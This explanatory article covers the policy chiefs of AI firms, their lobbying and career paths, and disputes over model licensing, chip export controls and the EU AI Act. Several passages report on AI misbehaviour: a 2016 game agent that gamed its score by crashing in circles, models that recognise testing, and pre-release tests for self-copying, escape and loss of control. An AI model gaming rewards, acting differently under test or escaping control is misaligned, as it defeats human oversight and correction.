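# Heads of policy and global affairs at AI labs and big technology firms

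## The people and the job

Companies that develop artificial intelligence employ senior executives to manage their dealings with governments. Their titles include head of policy, president of global affairs and chief global affairs officer, and the term "policy chief" covers them all. Some came from high public office. Nick Clegg was deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom before joining Facebook, now Meta, and Cédric O was France's junior minister for digital affairs before becoming an adviser to the French AI developer Mistral. Others had been lawyers, journalists or researchers and had never held a government post.

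A few terms are central to their disputes. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and laws usually define it by the computing power used to train it or by the developer's revenue. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates uses of AI in the European Union according to their risk and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. SB 1047 was a California bill that would have imposed safety duties and liability on developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law.

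### What a policy chief does

Most of the job is lobbying, which means meeting officials, or sending staff to meet them, to influence a decision. The Revolving Door Project, a Washington group critical of corporate influence on government, lists such contacts for Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI. According to one entry, based on an Axios report, Lehane was at the White House in March 2025 with a memo of the company's priorities, including federal preemption. According to another, he attended a meeting where President Donald Trump and the secretaries of state, treasury and commerce met representatives of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Salesforce.

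Legislators also call policy chiefs as witnesses. Christina Montgomery of IBM sat beside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and Brad Smith of Microsoft appeared before the same subcommittee that September. Testimony commits a company more than a private meeting does, because opponents can quote the transcript for years. Written comments attract less notice, but they let the policy team propose replacement wording when a government invites responses to a draft law or code. A changed definition or threshold may determine whether the rule covers a company's models.

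Policy chiefs also choose political allies. In September 2026 OpenAI hired three people for state policy, and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, noted their ties to both parties. Jessica Schumer, the daughter of the Democratic leader in the Senate, had been chief of staff at the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama. Caulder Harvill-Childs had worked for the Republican speaker of the Georgia House. Thomas MacLellan came from cybersecurity firms and the National Governors Association. Anthropic is starting a programme to advise candidates of both parties before the 2028 presidential election, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*.

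Governments are customers as well as regulators. In an interview for Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), Lehane said that the companies need light regulation and contracts from the government, and the government needs AI systems from them. He thought that managing the relationship might take a new hybrid of public and private bodies. This mutual dependence is normal for a policy chief, who may ask an administration for a lighter rule in the same month that colleagues are selling to it.

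In August 2026 Google was moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility from its research laboratory, Google DeepMind, into its global affairs department, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The move would put people who look for dangerous flaws in the company's models in the same department as those who assure governments that the models are under control. It raised concerns inside the company that, by working so close to lobbying, the team would lose some independence and become worse at finding risks in new models.

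### Company positions and private views

A policy chief speaks for an employer. Lawyers, product managers and the chief executive all help shape the company's position, and the policy chief defends it whether or not he or she would have chosen it. In a 2016 newspaper column, two years before he joined Facebook, Clegg called the company's culture grating. He may have changed his mind, or may have thought the company needed outsiders, but nobody could have worked out his 2016 opinion from his later speeches.

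It is often hard to tell whether a policy chief is stating company policy or a personal belief. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI's global affairs newsletter published *2028* (Lehane, 2026), an essay on AI as the main issue of the next presidential election. The newsletter labelled it a "personal essay" but gave Lehane's company title in the same sentence, and readers could not tell which parts were company policy. Better evidence of private conviction tends to come from colleagues, though it also has weaknesses. In *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026), Kaplan's associates said he had argued inside the company for consistency on free expression even when that was unpopular. They were speaking for an article about his departure, an occasion that seldom draws out criticism.

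A founder's views and financial interests usually align, and outsiders can rarely tell which came first. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and led its policy work until March 2026, so he helped to form the positions he defended. According to Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, he is worth an estimated $23.3 billion following the company's flotation on Nasdaq and has pledged 80% of his equity in it to charity, though the pledge is revocable.

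The policy chief also doesn't always have the last word on what a company wants. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). OpenAI says that it neither funds nor directs the committee. One OpenAI employee told Transformer, for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, that staff pressed Lehane to clarify the connection at a tense meeting in May 2026. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington whose comment Obsolete reprinted, said that congressional offices routinely describe the committee's wishes as OpenAI's and treat the committee, rather than the global affairs staff, as the company's real voice. This is only one lobbyist's view, but it shows why a policy chief's statement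 cannot settle what the company wants.

### Who they are and how they got there

The table lists the people who come up repeatedly in disputes over AI law. If the last column includes a year, the entry is accurate as of that year.

| Person | Company and policy post | Dates | Earlier public office | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | Anthropic, head of policy | 2021 to March 2026 | None | Head of public benefit, Anthropic |
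| Sarah Heck | Anthropic, head of public policy | From March 2026 | White House National Security Council staff | Head of public policy (March 2026) |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Anthropic, chief global affairs officer | From August 2026 | Justice of the California Supreme Court; White House staff | In post |
| Anna Makanju | OpenAI, vice president of global affairs | 2021 to 2024 | National Security Council staff; adviser to Vice President Biden | Vice president of global impact, OpenAI (2024) |
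| Chris Lehane | OpenAI, vice president of global policy, then chief global affairs officer | From 2024 | White House staff under Clinton | In post |
| Nick Clegg | Meta, vice president, then president of global affairs | 2018 to 2025 | UK deputy prime minister, 2010 to 2015 | General partner, Hiro Capital (2025) |
| Joel Kaplan | Meta, chief global affairs officer | From January 2025; at the company since 2011 | White House deputy chief of staff under George W. Bush | In post; leaves in 2027 |
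| Brad Smith | Microsoft, president | From 2015 | None | Vice chair and president (2025) |
| Kent Walker | Google, head of global affairs | From 2018; general counsel from 2006 | Federal prosecutor | President of global affairs (2025) |
| Cédric O | Mistral, co-founding adviser | From 2023 | French secretary of state for digital affairs, 2019 to 2022 | Adviser and shareholder (2024) |
| Irene Solaiman | Hugging Face, policy director, then chief policy officer | From 2022 | None | Chief policy officer (2025) |
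| Christina Montgomery | IBM, chief privacy and trust officer | In post in 2023 | None | Chief privacy and trust officer (2024) |
| Ned Finkle | Nvidia, vice president of government affairs | In post in January 2025 | None known | Vice president of government affairs (2025) |

Two of them only loosely fit the definition of a policy chief. O advised Mistral and held shares in it, while Audrey Herblin-Stoop ran its public affairs. Montgomery's Senate testimony made her IBM's public face on AI regulation, but Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce, headed the company's government affairs at the time.

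Elected or ministerial office is the rarest way into the job. Clegg led the Liberal Democrats, a British centrist party, into a coalition government in 2010, lost his seat in Parliament in 2017 and joined Facebook the next year. O never won an election, but was treasurer of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 presidential campaign and then an adviser in Macron's office before joining the government.

White House staff work is a more common start. Kaplan was deputy chief of staff for policy under George W. Bush and before that deputy director of the budget office, according to Meta's *Joel Kaplan*, and had also been a law clerk to Justice Antonin Scalia and an artillery officer in the Marines. Makanju worked on Russia and Europe for the National Security Council and for Joe Biden when he was vice president. Lehane left the Clinton administration for political consulting and led policy and communications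 at the home-rental company Airbnb from 2015 to 2021, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Chris Lehane*, then joined the investment firm Haun Ventures and the board of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, a profile by Lapowsky, treats two campaigns as Lehane's main credentials, one against local housing rules that threatened Airbnb and one against politicians hostile to cryptocurrency. OpenAI was hiring a campaigner when it made Lehane vice president of global policy, more than twenty years after the White House job. Tanna (2024), in *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports*, dated the appointment to August 2024.

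The remaining policy chiefs came from law, journalism or research. Smith was a lawyer in private practice before joining Microsoft in 1993, and Montgomery rose through IBM's legal department. Walker is a borderline case because he was in public service as a federal prosecutor in the early 1990s, but then spent a decade as a lawyer at technology companies before Google hired him. Clark wrote about supercomputers and neural networks for The Register and BusinessWeek and was policy director of OpenAI before Anthropic existed, according to AI for Good's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. Solaiman studied the release of language models at OpenAI, where she and Clark wrote together about the staged release of GPT-2, an early language model.

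OpenAI and Anthropic both first gave the job to Clark, a former journalist who knew the research, and later to people with White House experience. OpenAI chose Makanju and then Lehane, and Anthropic chose Heck and then Cuéllar. When Clark started, few governments had any AI policy to influence. By 2026 the job required more than the ability to explain a neural network. The Trump administration had at different points blacklisted Anthropic and put export controls on its models.

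### The changes of 2026

Anthropic reorganised twice. It created the Anthropic Institute on 11 March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026), and put Clark in charge as head of public benefit. The institute studies the effects of powerful AI on jobs, security and law, and combines the company's teams for stress-testing models, studying how people use them and economic research. Sarah Heck took over public policy at the same time. Anthropic listed that team's subjects as model safety and transparency, energy costs, infrastructure, export controls and democratic leadership in AI. Heck had worked on entrepreneurship and public diplomacy at the National Security Council, and later at the payments firm Stripe.

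Five months later Anthropic appointed Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and government relations worldwide. The announcement did not mention Heck. According to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026), Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and has the task of finding common ground with the Trump administration. Cuéllar is not the obvious person for that task, having been an assistant in Obama's White House. The company's spokesperson described Cuéllar as a consensus builder, and Oren Cass, a friend who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, expected Cuéllar to keep an open mind about the administration's positions.

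At Meta, Kaplan announced in October 2026 that he would leave the following year. Allen reported that Dina Powell McCormick, the company's president and vice chairman, would take over external affairs and that C.J. Mahoney, its chief legal officer, would also take on policy duties. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*, noted that forecasters expected large Democratic gains in November, which would leave a well-known Republican less useful in Washington. The timing fits that explanation, but the choice of successors fits it less well, since both served in Trump's first administration, Powell McCormick as a deputy national security adviser and Mahoney as deputy trade representative. Meta placed Democrats one rank lower. Rudl (2026), in *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta*, names Brian Rice, once an aide to John Kerry, and Michael Hacker, a former adviser to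 Congressman James Clyburn, and concludes that Meta wanted to look only slightly more bipartisan than before.

Powell McCormick's other duties are a better sign of where the job is going. Her main task is expanding Meta's data centres, which includes partnering with governments to build and finance them. Kaplan became known for defending personalised advertising against regulators, first of all in Europe. A successor who spends most of the week on power supply and construction will want different things from officials, starting with permits.

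OpenAI divided a job that Lehane had been doing alone. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, left in January 2026, and Lehane ran both communications and global affairs for the next ten months. In November the company hired Jill Hazelbaker, the president of Uber, as chief corporate affairs officer, to start in early December. Hazelbaker, who will report to Brockman, had refused an offer in the spring, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*. Constantin (2026), in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’*, lists her responsibilities as communications, reputation, the corporate brand, social media and partnerships. That list does not include government relations, and Lehane was still chief global affairs officer when his essay went out the day after the announcement, which leaves him with policy and lobbying. Ann O'Leary, a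 former chief of staff to Governor Newsom, became vice president of global policy in January, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026).

### The revolving door

The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and jobs in the industries that the office regulates or buys from. AI companies also recruit former officials for roles well below policy chief. Anthropic formed an advisory council of former senators and former defence, intelligence and energy officials (Anthropic, 2025). In November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, to advise on national security.

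Critics say companies pay for access, since a former official can get a call returned. Officials who hope to work for a company may also go easy on it while in government, which is one form of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it regulates. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, measures the value of access by tracking the fees of US lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. Their revenue fell by 24% when the senator left office. The lobbyists' knowledge of legislation had not changed, so the drop is a fair estimate of what clients had been paying for the connection.

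The defence is that governments and companies both need people who understand the other side. A policy chief who has drafted rules can tell engineers which demands are reasonable and officials which rules would fail in practice. There is also evidence for this. In *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014), Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi found that even politicians of the opposite party listened to one group of expert lobbyists. But they also found that lobbyists follow the politicians they know from one committee to another, whatever the subject, and that connections earn a more consistent premium than expertise. Both studies concern lobbyists, though, and an executive who directs a department of lobbyists may be worth hiring for other reasons.

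Cuéllar's appointment best supports the defence. He co-led a working group on frontier AI for the state of California, and its 2025 study informed SB 53, a state law on transparency for large AI developers. His party ties were no help with a Republican administration, so Anthropic presumably hired him for other reasons. A critic can answer that Cuéllar went from advising a state on how to regulate frontier developers to a senior post at one of them in little more than a year, and spent seven months in between as a trustee of the body that holds Anthropic to its public mission. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected the study, but this is still the kind of move that worries people about the revolving door.

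France provides something closer to a test, because its rules restrict former ministers' access to government but not their use of what they know. Former ministers need clearance from an ethics body, the High Authority for the Transparency of Public Life, for private work they take up within three years of leaving office. The authority can approve a plan, forbid it or attach conditions. When O left the government in May 2022 and set up as a consultant, the authority barred him for three years from lobbying ministers who had served alongside him or officials who had worked under him. If access were all he had to offer, he should have been of little use to a French AI company until 2025. But Mistral took him on as a co-founding adviser in 2023, and he later argued its case over the EU AI Act.

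The conditions suggest that Mistral wanted O for his knowledge, but they had gaps, so it could also have wanted his access to officials. They covered particular people in the French state, but not the European institutions, where member states and the Parliament were negotiating the Act. O could also still write and speak in public. In September 2023, while he was still banned from lobbying ministers, the French government named him to its advisory committee on generative AI, which gave him a legitimate channel to them.

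## Government permission for AI models and chip exports

A licensing rule forbids an activity, such as releasing a model or exporting a chip, until a government permits it. Weaker rules let the company proceed without permission. Registration requires it to tell an authority that a model exists, disclosure requires it to publish what it knows about the model, and an audit lets an outsider check. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early policy paper on the subject, presents disclosure and whistleblower protection as ways to keep regulators informed, but says voluntary certification is probably too weak to make developers meet safety standards. Its stronger options are a supervisor with the power to punish, or licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them.

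Companies treat model licences and chip licences differently. Anthropic wants strict licensing of chip exports, but Jack Clark wrote in 2024, when he ran its policy team, that he disagreed with requiring licences to develop AI. Microsoft endorsed licences for models in 2023, but in 2025 it lobbied against caps on chip exports to friendly countries.

### The proposals of 2023

According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 for a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability, including OpenAI's, and could take the licence away. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent experts would check the results. Altman thought a threshold based on computing power would be easiest to apply, but he preferred one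 based on capabilities, such as the ability to help someone create a new biological agent. Small companies, researchers and open-source projects would be exempt.

At the same hearing Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for "precision regulation", the company's term for regulating uses of AI according to their risk rather than regulating the technology itself. Congress would define the high-risk uses, and companies would have to assess the impact of their systems in those uses and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. Montgomery saw no need for a new agency, since existing regulators already had authority in their fields and waiting for a new one would delay action. Senator Chris Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether companies should need a licence to produce AI tools, Montgomery conceded "some of them potentially,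 yes".

Nine days later Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, backed Altman's proposal. Smith (2023), in *Governing AI*, set out different rules for different layers of the industry:

| Layer | Licence? | What Microsoft proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | No | Existing law applies. A bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages must still obey the law against discrimination |
| Highly capable models | Yes | Safety and security requirements before release, then a licence to deploy for permitted uses, with monitoring afterwards |
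| Data centres that train or run those models | Yes | Conditions on security, compliance with export controls, and human control of AI that runs critical infrastructure |

A new agency would issue the licences. In September 2023, Microsoft's president told the same subcommittee that the company supported the licensing regime proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (*Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, Smith, 2023).

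Microsoft's commercial interest is clearest in the data-centre licence. Licensed models could run only in licensed data centres, and Microsoft rents out data centres. Smith wrote that an operator would not have to be a giant cloud company and that the owner of a power grid, for example, might qualify by itself. But renting from a company that already had the licence would usually be cheaper than getting one.

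Google preferred to leave the work with existing regulators. In a May 2023 white paper, which Smith quoted with approval, Google asked governments to have each sector's regulators update their oversight to cover AI. In a submission to the Commerce Department the following month, it proposed a central body of technical experts to advise those regulators and opposed a "Department of AI".

### Whether licensing would work

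The argument for licensing frontier models has four premises: some of them can do grave harm, tests can reveal the danger before release, a regulator can judge the results, and the cost will not shut out rivals. The danger was largely hypothetical in 2023 and is much less so now. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and browser, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026). Finding such flaws is a large part of the work of exploiting them.

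Foreseeing harm is more difficult. Microsoft admitted in its blueprint that, even after rigorous testing, it had sometimes learned the limits of a model's abilities only from controlled releases to users. Altman made a similar point to the senators when he defended OpenAI's practice of releasing systems early, while they were still weak, to find out what they did. Licensing based on tests before release would therefore miss some dangers. Altman's proposal allowed for this by letting the agency withdraw a licence, and Smith's by requiring monitoring after release. Neither remedy works for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

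In 2023 the US government had few people who could judge such tests. When Senator John Kennedy asked who would be qualified to run the agency, Altman offered to send recommendations, which was awkward because the agency would have licensed his own company. The government has since built up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, and OpenAI and Anthropic submit models to it voluntarily. There is still a shortage outside government, and Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that a mature set of independent evaluators did not yet exist.

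The sharpest dispute is over competition. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) that licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to build them, and might make society less able to defend itself. A high threshold protects small developers, as Altman intended, but only until they grow large enough to compete with the firms above it. The fees and paperwork would probably matter little to a company that can afford a frontier training run. Delay and an official's freedom to refuse would matter more, since a developer can lose its lead during a few months' wait.

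### One model, two uses

An employer might use a model to rank job applicants, while a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital's network. Precision regulation suits the employer's case. The law would treat hiring as a high-risk use, and the employer would have to test the system for bias and tell applicants about it. Any discrimination would depend on the employer's criteria and on the score below which it rejects people. A regulator who licensed the model's developer months earlier would have known almost nothing about either. Smith accepted that developers and their customers can often test for such effects only in the finished application.

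A rule about uses adds little against a criminal who uses a model to hack into a hospital, because the break-in is already illegal and the criminal will not file an impact assessment. The developer is the only company that can act in advance, by testing the model for hacking ability and restricting who can use it. Senator Mazie Hirono raised this problem with Montgomery at the hearing, pointing out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. A rule based on uses cannot easily separate the two beforehand.

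That favours some control over the model, but simply approving or refusing it would be a poor form of control. The hospital's own engineers need the same ability to find flaws so that they can repair them, and withholding the model from everyone leaves them worse off if the attacker has another one. Microsoft's plan came closest to dealing with this, because its licences would cover permitted uses and companies would have to know their customers in sensitive cases. The plan also left hiring to existing law, roughly as IBM would have done.

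### Jack Clark and the charge of regulatory capture

Clark has written about AI risk more personally than most policy chiefs would. In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) published a talk called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". After a decade of watching abilities emerge as developers used more computing power, Clark was optimistic about the technology's progress and saw no technical obstacle ahead.

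Clark's fear came from how little developers understand or control the AI systems they make, which he described as grown more than designed. He gave the example of an OpenAI program that played a boat-racing game in 2016. It scored more points by driving in circles, crashing and catching fire than it could by finishing the race. Clark thought training a language model to be helpful posed the same problem, because the score used in training also only roughly matches what people want. He also worried that models had begun to write parts of the software used to build their successors. Newer models showed signs of recognising when they were being used as tools, which he found frightening whether or not they were self-aware.

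By May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI system would train a more powerful successor without human involvement at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. A month later, he and Marina Favaro reported in a post that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems. Fortune (2026) described the post as urging an industry-wide pause in development.

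For years Clark's policy proposals were milder than these fears might suggest. In his 2024 essay, *GPT2 five years on*, he listed ideas he increasingly disagreed with, including licences to develop AI, new bureaucracies that put up barriers to deployment, and a worldwide halt to development. He argued that governments seldom give back power once they have it, and cited as a warning the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which seemed to have discouraged the building of reactors. He wanted governments to measure what AI systems could do instead. In the October 2025 talk he went little further, asking the public to force companies to publish data on jobs, mental health and misbehaving models. In 2026 he changed his mind and argued for a pause.

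On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, responded to the talk by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic was using regulation to keep out smaller rivals, and he blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Amodei answered more fully, writing that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers (Amodei 2025, *A statement from Dario Amodei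 on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*).

The exemption addresses the complaint about startups, but it doesn't help a rival that has just grown past $500 million. Anthropic also gains customers from its reputation for caution, so public worry about AI may well help its sales. But a company that wanted to keep rivals out would have done better to ask for licences, which Clark had argued against. The charge was a weak account of Anthropic's policy in October 2025, though the company gave critics stronger grounds for it eight months later.

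### Blocking and testing in 2026

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a way to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It covers developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. The Next Web listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as meeting these thresholds. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up any of the other three. They would publish the results and give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models.

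Anthropic set out options for the blocking power. A government agency could act if a developer had not done the required work, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it had fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Suggested limits on the agency included requiring it to sue for these remedies and preventing it from acting on its own judgement of the risk.

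This is weaker than a licence, because a developer may release a model without asking and the government has to act to stop it. With both safeguards in place, the agency could not stop a model it considered dangerous if a qualified evaluator had found the risk acceptable. Anthropic anticipated that developers would look for lenient evaluators, and suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best at random in important cases. It also raised the possibility of licensing the evaluators, which would reintroduce licensing indirectly.

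OpenAI had moved further from its 2023 position. When Altman appeared before senators again in May 2025, he urged them to keep doing what had worked for American innovation, which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for a licensing agency. The Washington Post reported that he told them it would be disastrous to require government approval before release. In June 2026 the company took a position between the two. OpenAI's *public policy agenda* (2026) called for a federal law requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. CAISI would evaluate them before release, but officials would not decide whether the company could go ahead, according to CSO Online (2026). Chris Lehane said it was too early to discuss a government green light and that a robust system of evaluation had to come first, as *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026) reported.

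The tone was more urgent by September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned, including common tests and independent assessment. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (The Next Web, 2026) also lists a compulsory check, before deployment, on a model's alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had introduced this check for its Astra model before wider use inside the company, but he did not ask Congress to require it.

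The two companies now differ mainly over what should happen when a model does badly in its tests. Anthropic wants the law to provide a remedy. Under OpenAI's June proposal, a company could still release the model after the government learned of the danger, though few executives would want to have to defend that decision after an accident. The Next Web objected that large laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Lehane answered that the rules should cover only the handful of well-funded laboratories at the frontier.

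Microsoft, Google and IBM made their clearest statements on licensing in 2023, before the models that prompted these proposals existed, so those statements are only a rough guide to what the companies would accept now. Microsoft supported licensing, and Google wanted sector regulators to oversee AI. IBM hardened its position that September, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed a licensing regime, arguing that it would favour large incumbents. Microsoft's emphasis has since changed. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, it again divided AI into layers, this time to explain why it was spending more than $80 billion a year on infrastructure.

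### Export licences for chips

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a license from the Commerce Department to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, has opposed successive versions of the rule.

Nvidia argues that the controls take the Chinese market away from American companies without stopping China. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips buy Huawei's, and their money and engineering effort then improve Huawei's products. Nvidia had $17.1 billion of revenue from China in the financial year to January 2025, about 13% of its total. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and called the controls a failure. There is some evidence that Chinese engineering effort is going into Huawei's products. Clark reported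 in *Import AI 482* in 2026 that a research institute in Shenzhen had built a benchmark to help AI write faster software for Huawei's chips.

Supporters of the controls reply that computing power is China's main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, gave Congress an estimate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If supply is that tight, Nvidia's chips add to China's total rather than just replacing Huawei's. This argument is stronger for the next few years than for the long run, because the shortage also gives China a strong reason to build more factories.

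The disputes of 2025 began in the last week of the Biden administration with the diffusion rule, which capped chip exports to most countries and exempted only 18 close allies. The day the rule came out, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, attacked it as an overreach drafted in secret and praised the first Trump administration's approach. The second Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that the administration also agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

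Nvidia found it harder to get permission to sell in China. It had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within earlier export limits, but in April 2025 the US government required a licence for that too. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Huang took over much of the lobbying and met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that it would get its licences. In August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, so sales stayed small. In December Trump allowed exports of the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 on a standard measure of AI computing, performing about 990 trillion operations a second against 148 trillion.

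Anthropic opposed Nvidia at almost every stage. It supported the diffusion rule in April 2025 and asked for tighter limits. Ben Buchanan, one of the rule's main architects, was advising the company, according to Albergotti. When Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, Nvidia dismissed the accounts as tall tales. Nvidia agreed in November to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but two months later Amodei said that letting advanced Nvidia chips go to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". When Thompson put this remark to Clark in an interview, Clark compared AI to a factory that makes cars and nuclear weapons at the same time, and said the question is how to govern the factory.

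Microsoft favoured looser limits on chip exports to friendly countries, but not to China. In February 2025 Brad Smith asked the new administration to remove the caps on exports to countries such as India, Switzerland and the Emirates but to keep the diffusion rule's security standards. He warned that customers there would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers, an argument close to Nvidia's. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones when chips are scarce. Both positions suit Microsoft's business, since it buys chips in enormous numbers and rents out computing power around the world. Anthropic also backed the bill, Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill.

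The controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. On its *Policy* page, Anthropic asks the government to close loopholes in the chip controls and to keep strict limits on chipmaking equipment. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. To comply, data-centre operators have to know who is using their machines, a duty similar to the one Smith proposed for cloud companies in 2023. The Washington Sun reported that in early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the new defence bill, and lawmakers were waiting to see whether Trump would approve.

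## General-purpose and open models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most commercial AI systems did one job. The draft sorted uses by risk, so a company selling software to rank job applicants would have heavy duties, while a company selling a spam filter would have almost none. A general model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 did not fit this scheme because it could do both jobs, and its developer would not know which one a customer planned to use it for.

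AI companies disagreed about whether the law should bind the developer of a general-purpose model or only the businesses that put it to risky uses. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that intend to use AI for a high-risk purpose. Their position was close to IBM's precision regulation. But a small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. If the law puts every duty on that firm, the firm has to answer for faults that only the developer can find and fix.

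### What the Act requires of developers

The final Act regulates both. High-risk uses have their own rules, and developers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do many tasks and be built into many products, have separate duties. The main ones are in the European Commission's *Article 53* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

| Model | What its developer must do |
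|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Keep technical documentation for the authorities; explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it; adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law; publish a summary of the training content |
| The same, but free and open-source | Adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary |
| Model with "systemic risk", open or not | Everything in the first row; also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce large-scale risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its hardware |

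Under *Article 51* of the Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, according to its *General FAQ*.

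Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text used to train it can estimate the figure. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training software works out how to correct it. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

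6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold, so Meta cannot use the open-source exemption for this model. Compute is easy to calculate but only a rough guide to what a model can do. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would use about 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but it might do many tasks nearly as well.

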